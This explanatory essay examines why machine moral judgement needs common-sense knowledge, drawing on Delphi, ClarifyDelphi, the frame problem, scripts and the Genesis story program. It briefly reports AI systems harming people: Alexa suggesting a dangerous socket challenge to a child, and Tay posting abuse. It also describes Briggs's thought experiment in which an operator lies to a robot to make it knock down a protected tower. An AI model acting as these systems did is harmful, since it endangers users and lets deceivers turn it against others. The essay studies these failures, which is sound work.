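# Common-sense knowledge in machine moral judgement, and why text alone supplies it poorly

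## Common-sense knowledge and machine moral judgement: the basic ideas

Common-sense knowledge is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that a speaker assumes every listener has. A computer system needs a lot of it to judge whether actions are acceptable. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give the example of asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin. None of the words in that request is alarming. The request is wrong for reasons it leaves unstated: metal conducts electricity, the current in a wall socket can kill, and a child may not know either fact.

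A machine made a similar request in December 2021. A ten-year-old girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge. According to Deseret News (2021), the device suggested plugging a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touching a penny to the exposed prongs. The girl's mother shouted "No, Alexa, no!" The Daily Beast reported that Amazon promised to stop the device from recommending the challenge again. Blocking one challenge is a much smaller fix than giving a system the knowledge to recognise that the challenge is a bad idea.

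Such cases raise three questions. What does a moral judgement need everyday knowledge for? Why does text, the main material these systems learn from, contain so little of it? Do images and video supply the rest?

### What counts as common sense

*Commonsense Reasoning for Natural Language Processing* (Shwartz, 2021) describes common sense as basic practical knowledge and reasoning about everyday situations that most people share. For instance, people know that it is fine to leave a closet door open but not a fridge door, because the food might go bad.

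Researchers usually sort this knowledge by its subject. Physical common sense concerns objects and materials. It includes knowing that a glass that falls to the floor will probably shatter. Social common sense concerns what people want, feel and expect of one another. In a conference tutorial, Sap, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) give the example that bumping into people annoys them. Temporal common sense concerns when things happen and how long they last. Patients expect to wait days for a doctor who is on vacation, but only minutes for one who is out for a walk. One judgement can draw on all three kinds. Knowing that the coin is dangerous is physical knowledge, knowing that a child will readily do what an adult suggests is social knowledge, and knowing that a shock comes too fast for a bystander to step in is temporal knowledge.

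Many simple facts are not common sense, because people don't assume that everyone else knows them. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, lists some that are: you have to be awake to eat; half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat observes that stating such facts to another adult would be "confusing or insulting", since the listener would wonder why the speaker had mentioned them. This is why "everyone knows it" belongs in the definition. People leave these facts out because they assume that others already know them, and the omission contributes to reporting bias, the mismatch between how often things happen or hold and how often people write about them.

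Knowledge that people look up or learn at school differs from common sense. It is a simple fact that male seahorses give birth, but most people learned it from a book or a documentary. Do, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, call this referenced knowledge. They found two features that best distinguish common sense from it: people can acquire common sense through their own experience, and common sense rests on mutual belief alone. They estimate that about 27% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, a widely used test, and 56% of those in its successor require referenced knowledge. A high score on either test may therefore reflect referenced knowledge rather than common sense.

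"Everyone" is also an idealisation. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (2020) quotes a definition used by DARPA, the US defence research agency, on which common sense covers things "shared by nearly all people" that need no debate. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, looked at how far people do share it. They used answers from 2,046 people to a pool of 4,407 statements, with 50 statements for each person. For every statement the participants answered two questions: do you agree, and do you think most other people would agree? A person's consensus score is the share of statements on which their own answer matches the majority's. Their awareness score is the share on which they predict the majority correctly. The overall score is the geometric mean of the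 two:

common-sense score = √(consensus × awareness)

Either holding unusual beliefs or misjudging what others believe is enough to lower a person's score. The formula therefore covers both parts of what "everyone knows it" means, that people have the knowledge and that they know others have it.

The scores varied widely from person to person. Of the 21 people who rated the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up", only 12 agreed with it. This gives little reason to doubt that people share basic knowledge about coins and electrical sockets, because participants agreed with one another much more often on plain, literal statements than on figures of speech. But it suggests that "everyone" means most members of some community, which matters more for knowledge about manners than for knowledge about electricity.

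Artificial intelligence researchers have treated common sense as a central problem for decades. Lenat's CYC project, which began in 1984, took a person-century of work to enter about a million everyday assertions into a computer by hand. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) concludes that such research, which encodes knowledge in formal languages, had still not produced a successful common-sense system of any great breadth. Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, recalls that the goal came to seem so hopeless that researchers who wanted to be taken seriously avoided the term "common sense". Systems that learn from large amounts of text revived interest in the goal.

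### Norms, defaults and exceptions

Almost everything people know by common sense has exceptions. Another of Lenat's examples is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. However, you can see a person's heart during heart surgery, and you can't see their nose in total darkness. Facts of this sort are defeasible, which means they hold by default but fail in some circumstances.

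In defeasible reasoning, new information can remove the support for a conclusion. Ordinary deductive logic doesn't allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when any other premise is added. Everyday reasoning is often defeasible. For example, "she is reading" supports "what she is doing is fine", but "she is reading and she is driving" does not. A system that reasons about daily life has to be able to withdraw conclusions as well as reach them.

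A norm is a shared expectation about how people should act. Some norms are moral, such as the one against hurting people, and some are merely social, such as the one against commenting on someone's weight. Jiang and colleagues don't separate the two, citing arguments from moral psychology that no coherent line divides them. They therefore count both "it's rude" and "it's wrong" as moral judgements in their data. This avoids a difficult dispute over where the boundary lies, but it also means that a system can earn part of its score by understanding etiquette well.

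Norms are defeasible in the same way as facts. Killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong again. Following these judgements requires knowledge about bears and children that the sentences mostly leave unstated. Knowledge does not settle every case, however. When a lie would protect a loved one's feelings, the norm against lying conflicts with the norm against hurting people close to you, and someone who has all the facts may still hesitate.

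### What a machine's moral judgement is

A machine moral judgement is a system's output on whether an action is acceptable. It may be a yes or a no, a short phrase such as "it's irresponsible", or several paragraphs of argument. To score these outputs, most researchers collect verdicts from people and count how often the system's verdict matches. The score measures how well the system predicts those people's verdicts, not whether the verdicts are right.

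Philosophers call a claim about what people believe to be right descriptive, and a claim about what is right normative. Jiang and colleagues describe their work as descriptive. They trained their system, Delphi, to predict the judgements of US participants, and they say they are not trying to prescribe a "moral truth". *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the Delphi paper, questions whether the two can be separated so neatly, because a moral judgement is inherently a statement about how things ought to be. Delphi's training data are descriptive, but its answers work as normative claims when people use it. The data record what certain people said, in this case mainly educated, white Americans, yet a user who types in a plan and gets back "it's wrong" will take the reply as advice. If the raters share a prejudice, a system that predicts their judgements perfectly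 will reproduce that prejudice and still get a perfect score.

The gap between agreement and truth is narrower for everyday facts. We can establish that a coin conducts electricity without a theory of ethics. A system that approves of the socket request because it lacks that fact is wrong on both the descriptive and the normative reading.

Judging well is also different from being moved to act well. People sometimes tell lies they know are wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current language models lack moral competence in a strong sense, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) follows Haas and colleagues in using a less demanding definition, under which a system has moral competence if it produces acceptable outputs for appropriate reasons. Acceptable outputs alone are only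 moral performance. A model could imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

Recent models do well at the narrower skill of noticing what matters in a case. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, a paper from June 2026, compared marking guides for the moral analysis of cases written by people with ones written by leading models. The models' guides covered 83 to 89% of the considerations in the human ones. This is good evidence about what the models can identify, but it doesn't show how they would act. Common-sense knowledge matters mostly for identifying these considerations. A system needs it to tell that an action is harmful, but may still do harm even with that knowledge.

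### General knowledge and particular facts

A judgement about the socket also depends on particular facts about the situation, such as whether the socket has power and whether the child is four or fourteen. These differ from general knowledge, which describes what usually holds in the world, such as that metal conducts electricity and that young children often do not know this. If an electrician has cut the power and is teaching a teenager to test a dead outlet, the general knowledge is unchanged, but the verdict may well be different.

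An example in Choi's essay shows how the two combine. In a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard, two monsters run through a tunnel, one behind the other. Viewers see at once that the monster behind is chasing the one in front, that it means harm, and that the one in front is afraid. Yet the monsters' faces are identical. The drawing supplies the particular facts, two monsters and a tunnel, and viewers add the hostility and fear from their general knowledge of chases. Viewers drop these conclusions if someone tells them that the monsters are practising a dance.

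A judge who lacks a particular fact can ask for it, but only if they have enough general knowledge to see that it matters. Someone who has never heard that electricity is dangerous will not think to ask whether the socket is live. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise tests of moral competence for seldom checking whether a model recognises that it needs more information. Most tests give the model a scenario with the morally relevant features already picked out, then assess its verdict. Their own method also scores whether the model recognises when information is missing.

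Images can supply both particular facts and general knowledge. A photograph that accompanies a question shows particular facts, such as that the person with the book is behind the wheel of a moving car. Millions of photographs in a model's training data can teach it general knowledge, such as what people normally do in cars. This makes experiments that add pictures easy to misread. If a system judges better when it sees a photograph of the scene, it may only have learned who was driving. If it answers text-only questions better after training on pictures, that would be evidence that it had learned something general from them.

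### How the models learn

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that engineers train to predict text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the values slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next, which over many examples reduces the average of −log p(next token | tokens so far). Some earlier models, such as Google's BERT, learned to fill in hidden words in the middle of a sentence instead. After enough repetitions, the network picks up grammar and a fair amount about the world, because both help it predict words. Shwartz noted in 2021 that language models rated "a musician plays a musical instrument" as more plausible than the same sentence about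 a dancer. However, training rewards matching what people wrote, whether or not it is true or typical. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations, ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. This further training turns the text predictor into an assistant and also shapes how it answers moral questions.

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text. In a common design, a separate network, the image encoder, divides the picture into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for tokens, and the language model then predicts text from the picture and the words together. For video, the system samples still frames and processes them as a series of pictures. Developers train such models on large collections of images with captions supplied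 by people or other models, and later on questions and answers about images. Many image encoders are first trained separately to match pictures with their captions. In all this training, success depends on predicting text or matching it to pictures. Learning that a kettle rests on the counter rather than floating above it does little to help a network connect a photograph with the words "our new kitchen". What a model learns from pictures therefore depends partly on what people think is worth mentioning about them.

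## What common-sense knowledge does in a moral judgement

### The socket request, step by step

Judging the socket request from Jiang and colleagues requires several kinds of common-sense knowledge, and breaking the judgement into six steps shows where each is needed. People rarely go through these steps consciously, and a machine need not take them in this order, but a mistake at any step can lead to the wrong verdict.

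1. Identify the act. The adult touches nothing. The act is a request, and most requests are harmless, so the judge has to see this one as a way of getting a child to do something. The judge also has to work out what the child would do. A coin pressed against the plastic cover of a socket has no effect. The danger comes from pushing it against the metal contacts, which a child might well do.
2. Add the unstated facts. Coins are metal, metal conducts electricity, sockets in homes usually have power, and the child will hold the coin in bare fingers.
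3. Predict the outcome. Current may pass through the coin into the child. It may also start a fire. According to Deseret News, experts warned of both dangers when a "penny challenge" spread on TikTok. The judge doesn't have to be sure that harm will follow, because a serious risk with nothing to gain is enough.
4. Infer what each person knows and intends. A young child may not know about the danger and will tend to trust an adult. The adult almost certainly does know, so the request looks malicious or reckless. An adult who somehow didn't know would deserve less blame, but the request would be just as dangerous.
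5. Find the norms that apply. People should not expose others to serious danger, and they should take special care with children.
6. Check for exceptions. The adult may have cut the power first. Nothing in the description suggests this, so the default verdict stands and the request is wrong.

The Alexa incident went wrong around the third step. *Amazon's Alexa tells 10-year-old child to touch penny to exposed plug socket* (Haq, 2021) reports that the device introduced the challenge as something it had found on the web. According to *Alexa told a child to do potentially lethal 'challenge'* (ANI, 2021), it seems to have taken the idea from an article that described the challenge as dangerous. If so, the missing knowledge was on the page. The device read out the instructions without the warning, which a parent would have read first. The girl told her mother that she was too smart to try the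 challenge, but the device had no information to show that.

Now suppose the socket is a museum exhibit that the staff have disconnected. The request is the same, coins still conduct, and the norm against endangering children still holds. The only change is at step 2, where the socket no longer carries current. The prediction at step 3 therefore changes from a possible electrocution to a click of metal on metal. Without danger, the norm at step 5 no longer counts against the request, although a lesser one might, such as a museum rule against touching the exhibits. The verdict changes from wrong to acceptable even though the moral principles are the same.

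The inferences about people change as well. An adult who knows that the exhibit is dead is probably showing the child how a socket works. An adult who thinks it is live and makes the request anyway has done something terrible, even though the child comes to no harm. Step 6 also becomes more complicated, because a child who enjoys the game at the museum may try it at home. A judge who thinks of this might still advise against the request, but nothing in the words "disconnected museum exhibit" indicates the risk.

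Changing a single word can have the same effect. Delphi rated throwing a ball as okay, throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meatball as rude. The norms against injuring people and bad manners hold in all three cases, but a reader needs to know about metal and food to tell which norm matters.

### Is the knowledge a prerequisite?

These examples suggest a general argument with four premises:

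1. Whether a concrete act is acceptable depends partly on non-moral facts, such as whether a wire carries current.
2. Descriptions of acts leave most of these facts out.
3. A judge has to fill them in from general knowledge.
4. No finite list of rules covers every case, so nobody can spare the judge this work by writing all the verdicts down beforehand.

If all four are true, a system can't judge everyday acts reliably without a large stock of common-sense knowledge.

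Few people would dispute that moral verdicts on concrete acts depend on non-moral facts. Someone who judges acts by their consequences needs to know the consequences, and someone who thinks lying is always wrong still needs to know whether the speaker believed the statement. The main exceptions are descriptions that already contain the verdict, such as "treating someone cruelly". Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, gives the example of teaching a child not to hit his brother with a bat. A good explanation starts with the value of other people, then says that harming someone goes against that value, and finally that hitting him with a bat would harm him. Only the last step is background knowledge about causes; the others are evaluation. Olson argues that systems should learn the two separately, and that training directly on verdicts mixes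 them.

How much a description leaves out depends on who wrote it. A court judgment contains far more detail than a one-line question to a chatbot. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence of the gaps in short descriptions. For each of 6,425 situations, five people wrote what they would want to know before giving advice. More than one person wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of the situations. For "tipping people decently", one person asked what the people had done and another asked whether the tipper could afford it. Some of the variety is only in the wording, but much of it reflects real gaps in the descriptions. The questions also depend on knowledge people already had. For example, "Was the service good?" makes sense only to someone who knows that tips reward service.

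The third premise is easier to challenge, because a system might rely on past verdicts instead of general knowledge, giving each new case the verdict people gave to similar ones. It might call the socket request dangerous because other sentences about children and sockets carried that label. This can work well for familiar cases, and with enough examples it might work for museum exhibits too. It fails when similar words describe different facts, or when different words describe the same facts. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Albrecht and others in which language models outscored people on ethics tests, yet reversed their verdicts when the researchers reworded cases without changing the moral content. Kilov and colleagues compare such models to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions, which would reproduce common errors such as the belief that multiplying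 always makes a number larger.

Olson objects that relying on past verdicts leaves too much to luck, since the system will be right only if the people it learned from were right. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was posting abuse within hours. Olson proposes, but does not run, a test in which a system is trained on sound verdicts and then on data that reverse them, to see which judgements it keeps. The system should give up a convention, such as what to wear to a meeting, but should still judge it wrong to hit people with bats.

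This doesn't show that the knowledge must be stored as sentences about coins and current. A network that predicts verdicts accurately across many small changes in the facts has probably learned something about why those changes matter. Delphi also learned from more than verdicts, since Jiang and colleagues built it on a model already trained on common-sense questions. They did so because moral judgements often require understanding how the world works.

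The argument needs only the claim that no finite list of rules about easily recognised features, such as sockets and coins, gives the right verdict every time. "Never ask a child to touch a socket with a coin" fails for the museum exhibit, and adding "unless the socket is disconnected" fails when the adult believes it is live. The claim would be false if it included rules of every kind, because a single principle, such as "maximise happiness", can cover every act. Philosophers disagree about whether morality rests on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) calls those who think morality is best understood through principles generalists, and those who deny this particularists. A generalist may believe in "maximise happiness" alone, but that principle is useless to someone who doesn't know what an electric shock does to a child.

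Jiang and colleagues faced this gap when they added rules to a version of Delphi. They took ten principles from the moral philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill". The phrase "shooting a bear to save your child" doesn't mention killing. Before applying the rules, they therefore used a separate model to generate likely but unstated facts about an event, such as that the shooter kills the bear.

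### Asking for the missing facts

A system could also ask the user instead of filling the gaps itself. Pyatkin and colleagues built ClarifyDelphi to do this. In their approach, a question is worth asking if its plausible answers would push the verdict in opposite directions. For example, offering someone a cup of coffee is usually fine, but offering it to a toddler is irresponsible, so it makes sense to ask who was offered the coffee. Asking when it was offered would be less useful because few answers would change the verdict.

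The researchers turned this idea into a training signal. One model proposes a question about a situation. A second model imagines two answers, one that strengthens the usual verdict and one that weakens it. A third merges each answer with the situation, giving sentences such as "offering a cup of coffee to a toddler". Delphi then gives each sentence a probability of being bad, okay or good. The reward for the question is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, S for the strengthening answer and W for the weakening one:

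reward = ½ KL(S ‖ M) + ½ KL(W ‖ M), where M is the average of S and W

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The reward is zero if Delphi gives the same probabilities after either answer, and highest if it puts all its probability on a different verdict after each. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely, then trains the first model to generate questions with high rewards.

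To test the questions, Pyatkin and colleagues asked people to judge a situation, then think of one answer that would support their judgement and one that would flip it. ClarifyDelphi's questions scored 0.44 for allowing both kinds of answer. Always asking "why" scored 0.37, and the question-writing model without reinforcement learning scored 0.34. The lead over "why" is modest. Asking about motives takes little knowledge of coffee or toddlers, and the answer often matters.

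Choosing a more specific question takes common-sense knowledge. To recognize why it matters who received the coffee, a system has to represent that the recipient could be a toddler and that coffee is bad for toddlers.

Faulty knowledge leads to the wrong questions. Pyatkin and colleagues also tried generating many questions and picking the one whose imagined answers made Delphi's verdicts differ most. Those answers flipped Delphi's verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi. Yet people gave the selected questions a score of only 0.35, so the method had found questions that affected Delphi's judgements more than people's.

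Later models are good at noticing gaps in familiar cases. In 2025, Kilov and colleagues asked people to compare answers from six language models with answers from non-experts on 12 published scenarios. Four of the models did significantly better than the non-experts at identifying further information that might matter, even though the researchers had selected the best human answer for each scenario. However, the models may have seen some of the scenarios in training. Getting the missing information also requires someone who can answer in time and is willing to tell the truth.

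### The frame problem

Whether a system asks for facts or infers them, it has to decide which ones are worth considering. It matters whether the child's hands are wet, but normally not what colour the socket is or what day of the week it is. Nobody could check every fact about a situation before reaching a verdict. The frame problem is philosophers' name for the difficulty of finding the facts that matter without checking all the others.

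The name comes from a narrower problem in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with an object that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. A program with one rule for how painting changes colour and another for how moving changes position can't deduce that the object in the garden is blue, because neither rule rules out moving changing its colour. The programmer can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour, but most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a program with M actions and N properties would need almost M × N such rules. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 rules stating facts that are obvious to people.

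Researchers have more or less solved this version by developing logics in which a program assumes that nothing changes unless it has evidence to the contrary. For example, the program assumes that moving an object doesn't change its colour, unless the object is moved into a pot of paint.

The wider problem of deciding which facts to check remains. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea has to update its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was resting in the cup, it has to update the spoon's location too. Checking every stored fact after every movement would take too long, but checking only facts about the cup would miss the spoon. Limiting the check to relevant facts doesn't help by itself, because relevance depends on the task. A robot making tea has to record that it can now fill the cup, while a robot cleaning the cupboard has to record that the shelf is now clear. A programmer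 could write rules for what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context, which again means picking out its relevant features. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, applies the problem to moral judgement. Researchers in machine ethics had mostly worked on how a robot should reason once it has the morally important facts, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. Briggs points out that even a perfect moral reasoner will go wrong if its inputs are wrong. To isolate errors caused by the inputs, he imagines a robot with one trivial rule, that it is unethical to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. Applying this rule takes no moral skill, so any violation must come from a failure to understand the situation.

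The first robot, M1, refuses an order to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else. The operator then steers it until it faces the tower and tells it to go straight. M1 obeys and knocks the tower down, because it has no rule connecting forward movement with falling towers. That rule is easy to add, but the robot would also need rules for cases where the red tower stands behind another one or a neighbouring tower could topple into it. It would need many more if it could also throw and repaint things. With too few rules, a robot will miss some consequences of its actions, which a malicious operator can exploit, but with enough rules it may spend so long checking for tricks that it never acts. Briggs suggests that a robot could check less when it trusts the operator more, but it would then need a way to estimate trust.

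Horgan and Timmons (2009) argue in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* that the frame problem supports the view that exceptionless general principles can't fully capture morality, and that people can master morality without them. The second claim is easier to accept. People do pick out what matters without consulting a complete set of rules, so a machine might learn to do this too. The first claim needs further argument, because such principles could capture morality even if minds can't work by applying them. In chess, for example, a short set of rules determines the best move in every position, although no player can work it out for all of them.

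The frame problem arose for programs that store facts as separate sentences, which language models do not do. Philosophers disagree about whether neural networks face it too, but researchers can test how well models pick out what matters. Kilov and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 12 new scenarios that buried the morally relevant features among irrelevant details. Several of the six models did significantly worse than people at finding those features, although all six had at least matched people on the published scenarios.

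Newer models do better. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight models on 1,000 short cases. They added irrelevant details, unrelated stories or old chat conversations, and compared the moral features each model listed with and without the additions. They measured similarity with a network that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Average similarity was 0.80 to 0.86, well above the 0.57 to 0.69 for answers about unrelated cases. A much smaller model from 2024 fell to roughly that lower level under several conditions, which suggests the measure can detect failure.

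This is good evidence that current models can ignore irrelevant facts. It is weaker evidence about whether they can think of relevant ones, because the additions left the relevant features in place. Ignoring the colour of the socket is a different skill from realising that it might be disconnected. The measure also doesn't show whether the features a model listed were the right ones.

### Inferring what people believe and intend

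Chess programs avoid the wider frame problem because the facts that could matter in chess are fixed in advance. Confining a moral judge to a single task doesn't guarantee the same protection, since M1 fails even in Briggs's room of soda cans, which is about as narrow as a domain can be. Giving the robot better knowledge of towers would not be enough, because the operator can also lie to it. Briggs therefore also requires the robot to correctly infer the beliefs and intentions of the people it works with.

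He shows why with a series of imagined robots. GI-1, short for "gullible idiot", accepts whatever the operator says. When the operator claims that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, it knocks the tower down. GI-2 trusts its sensors over the operator's word, so this trick fails, but it still knocks the tower down when the operator claims that the owner has given the tower away, which no sensor can check. GI/PS-1, in which PS stands for "paranoid skeptic", stops believing anything the operator says after an unethical order. This defeats the liar but makes the robot useless to honest people, since a user who has merely forgotten which tower is whose can't correct the mistake.

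A better robot would distinguish malice from error. According to Briggs, it would have to find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the order will bring down the protected tower, and still wants the order carried out. In his example, the operator orders the robot to go straight, the robot points out that it would hit the red tower, and the operator apologises. The same checks work for the socket. An adult who believes the power is off needs only a warning, but one who knows it is on and repeats the request is trying to hurt the child.

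Briggs admits that he has no full solution, since the robot would have to judge the operator's honesty partly from what the operator tells it. His robots are thought experiments, so they show how a design can fail but not how often real systems do. Still, they show that a narrow domain helps if the designer can limit what people may tell the system as well as what the system may do. A chess program meets this condition because its opponent can only make moves, but a voice assistant doesn't if it takes requests from anyone in the house.

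A system that met both of Briggs's requirements could still do wrong. The malicious operator in his example understands towers, sensors and ownership better than any of the robots do, and uses that understanding to get the red tower knocked down.

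## Why judging an action often means understanding a story

The order "go straight", which brought down Briggs's red tower, was wrong only because of the events that led up to it. To judge the order, a system needs story understanding, which means working out the unstated causes, goals, beliefs and consequences that connect the events of a narrative.

*The Genesis Enterprise* (Winston and Holmes, 2018) gives an example in which one sentence determines how a killing is judged. George runs into his wife, Martha, and her lover, Alex, at a bar. The two men despise each other. George yells at Alex, Alex brandishes a knife, and George shoots him dead. Genesis, a story-reading program developed at MIT, labels this self-defence. If a user asks what would change had Alex not brandished the knife, the program deletes that sentence, analyses the story again and changes the label to spiteful violence,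 even though George still shoots Alex dead.

Other changes to the story would matter just as much, and a description of the shot alone would leave them out. If George fires first and misses, and Alex then draws the knife, Alex is the one defending himself. If Alex stabbed George last month and George finds him unarmed today, the shot is revenge. If George knows that the knife is a stage prop, he can't claim that he feared it. If he mistakes a phone for a knife, he has killed a harmless man, and how much people blame him will depend on how reasonable the mistake was.

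A judge may also have to keep track of who knows what. The Genesis program processes a story based on *Les Misérables* in which Jean Valjean commits a crime and later repents. Inspector Javert is absent when Valjean repents, so the program infers that Javert still considers him a criminal. A reader who forgot that Javert was absent would think him more malicious than he is.

### Scripts

Much of what connects events is routine. Schank and Abelson (1975) introduced the term "script" for knowledge about mundane situations in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, and described SAM, a program that used scripts to understand stories. Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* defines a script as a chain of causes and effects that describes the normal sequence of events in a familiar situation. His restaurant script has four roles (customer, waitress, chef and cashier) and four scenes (entering, ordering,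 eating and leaving). Each action makes the next one possible. For example, the customer can't order without first finding out what the restaurant serves.

Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, show what a script adds to a three-sentence story: "John went to a restaurant. He ordered lasagna. Later, he paid and left." The story doesn't mention that John sat down, that someone cooked the lasagna, or that he ate it and received a bill. Readers easily answer questions about all of these because the word "restaurant" brings the whole script to mind.

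People largely agree on what these scripts contain. When Bower and colleagues asked 33 students to list what people do at a restaurant, the students mentioned 730 actions, and only four were mentioned by just one student. In later experiments, readers tended to confuse actions stated in a text with actions implied only by the script.

Suppose the last sentence of the story said only "Later, he left." Many readers would assume that John had paid, and some might later remember reading that he had. The assumption is usually right, but if John had not paid, it could lead readers to miss that he had done something wrong.

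Scripts also don't show which departures from routine matter morally. Schank treats eating and paying as the two crucial parts of the restaurant script. A customer who pays and leaves without eating has done something odd, while one who eats and leaves without paying has probably done something wrong. To tell these apart, a judge needs to know why customers pay, not just that they usually do.

In another of Schank's examples, John wants to become chief supervisor at a plant, so he decides to get some arsenic. Few people have a script for this, yet readers immediately suspect a murder plot, even though the text mentions neither a victim nor a killing. They know that only one person can usually hold such a post, that someone may already hold it, and that arsenic kills. If John wanted to get rid of rats instead, getting arsenic would look harmless.

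Schank explains such cases with plans, which are general knowledge about how people reach their goals. For example, a person who wants something that belongs to someone else can ask for it, give a reason, offer a favour or an object in return, steal it, threaten the owner or overpower them. All serve the same goal, but some are acceptable and others are crimes. A judge therefore has to work out what a person wants and how they are trying to get it.

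### Situation models

A script describes restaurant visits in general. To follow a story about one visit, a reader also needs a situation model, which *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) defines as an integrated mental representation of a described state of affairs. *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* proposes that readers connect events along five dimensions: time, space, protagonist, causality and intentionality.

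The lasagna story has a connection of each kind. John orders before he pays (time), and both events happen in the restaurant (space). "He" is John throughout (protagonist). He owes money because he ordered food (causality), and he probably came because he was hungry (intentionality). The script supplies much of this, but the model ties it to John and keeps it available for later. If the story then mentions tomato stains on his shirt, the reader can guess that they came from the lasagna.

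Readers also revise their models as they read. *Narrative Text Comprehension*, by Diakidoy, Kakas and colleagues, illustrates this with a story about Papa Joe, who takes his shotgun into the forest, stops when he sees two turkeys, aims at one and pulls the trigger. Readers infer, without being told, that he is hunting. They reject alternatives such as target practice because hunting explains more of what he does. They also infer that the turkey is dead or injured. Then Papa Joe opens the gun and finds it empty, so readers have to drop that inference and conclude that he did not shoot the turkey.

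Diakidoy and colleagues represent this revision with defeasible rules and an order of priority among them:

- Aiming at something and pulling the trigger causes the gun to fire at it.
- If the gun is not loaded, it does not fire.
- The rule about unloaded guns takes priority over the rule about triggers.

When the gun in the story turns out to be empty, the program infers that it was also empty earlier. The stronger rule then overrides the conclusion that the gun fired, so the program also withdraws the conclusion that there was an injury. It still concludes that Papa Joe was hunting, because that never depended on the gun firing.

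If he had aimed at a person, finding the gun empty would turn a killing into a failed attempt, but his intention would be as bad as before. A system that stored the connections could withdraw its conclusion that someone died and keep its conclusion about his intention, whereas one that stored only a single verdict, such as "he shot someone", would have to start again.

### How Genesis finds revenge

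Genesis puts many of these ideas into a working program. Winston, in *The Strong Story Hypothesis and the Directed Perception Hypothesis*, described an early version in 2011. It could find revenge in a summary of *Macbeth* that contains neither the word nor a synonym. The process has four steps:

1. Read a summary. A person writes the plot in simple English, including that Duncan is Macduff's friend, that Macbeth murders Duncan and that Macduff kills Macbeth. The program translates each sentence into a structured record of who did what to whom.
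2. Apply common-sense rules. One rule is that if X kills Y, Y becomes dead. Another is that harming someone's friend harms that person too, so Macbeth has harmed Macduff.
3. Look for missing explanations. The summary gives no reason for Macduff to kill Macbeth. A rule containing the word "may" allows that people sometimes kill those who anger them. The program uses such rules only when it has no other explanation, since most angry people kill nobody.
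4. Search for larger patterns. Winston calls these reflection patterns. In the one for revenge, X's harming Y leads to Y's harming X, possibly through many steps in between.

The search finds this chain:

Macbeth murders Duncan → Macbeth harms Macduff → Macbeth angers Macduff → Macduff kills Macbeth → Macduff harms Macbeth

Macbeth harms Macduff, and Macduff then harms Macbeth, so the program identifies revenge. In one run, it used 16 common-sense rules to add 16 inferences to the 33 statements in the summary.

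The same pattern applies to countries. Winston also gave the program a short account of the 2007 cyberattack on Estonia. Estonia moves a war memorial, which insults Russia, and someone then attacks Estonia's computer networks. The program infers that the insult harmed and angered Russia, that Russia therefore wanted to damage something Estonia values, and that Russia carried out the attack. It again reports revenge. It also compares the harms on a scale that political scientists use to rate conflict, where the revenge in *Macbeth* is tit for tat and the cyberattack is an escalation. This matters morally because people often excuse a proportionate response more readily than an excessive one.

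In the Estonian case, the program inferred that Russia was the attacker because Russia had a motive, though the account mentions only "someone" attacking the networks and Winston himself calls the Russian attack "alleged". Readers make the same inference when they hear about an insult followed by an attack, and they are often right. But a story can make sense and still be false, so a moral judge that fills gaps this way may accuse an innocent party.

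### What people had to write by hand

People supplied all of this knowledge. The 2011 version had about two dozen common-sense rules and a dozen reflection patterns, which Winston found surprisingly few for what the program could do. By 2018, according to Winston and Holmes, the team had written about 100 rules and a few dozen patterns, and had prepared around 1,000 stories, most only a few sentences long.

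The researchers often found a missing rule only when the program failed. At first, Genesis missed the revenge in *Macbeth* because it had no rule connecting Macduff's anger to his killing of Macbeth. The researchers then added the rule that people may kill those who anger them. This is a reasonable way to build a program, but success on *Macbeth* is then weak evidence of how the program would do on a story the researchers had never seen.

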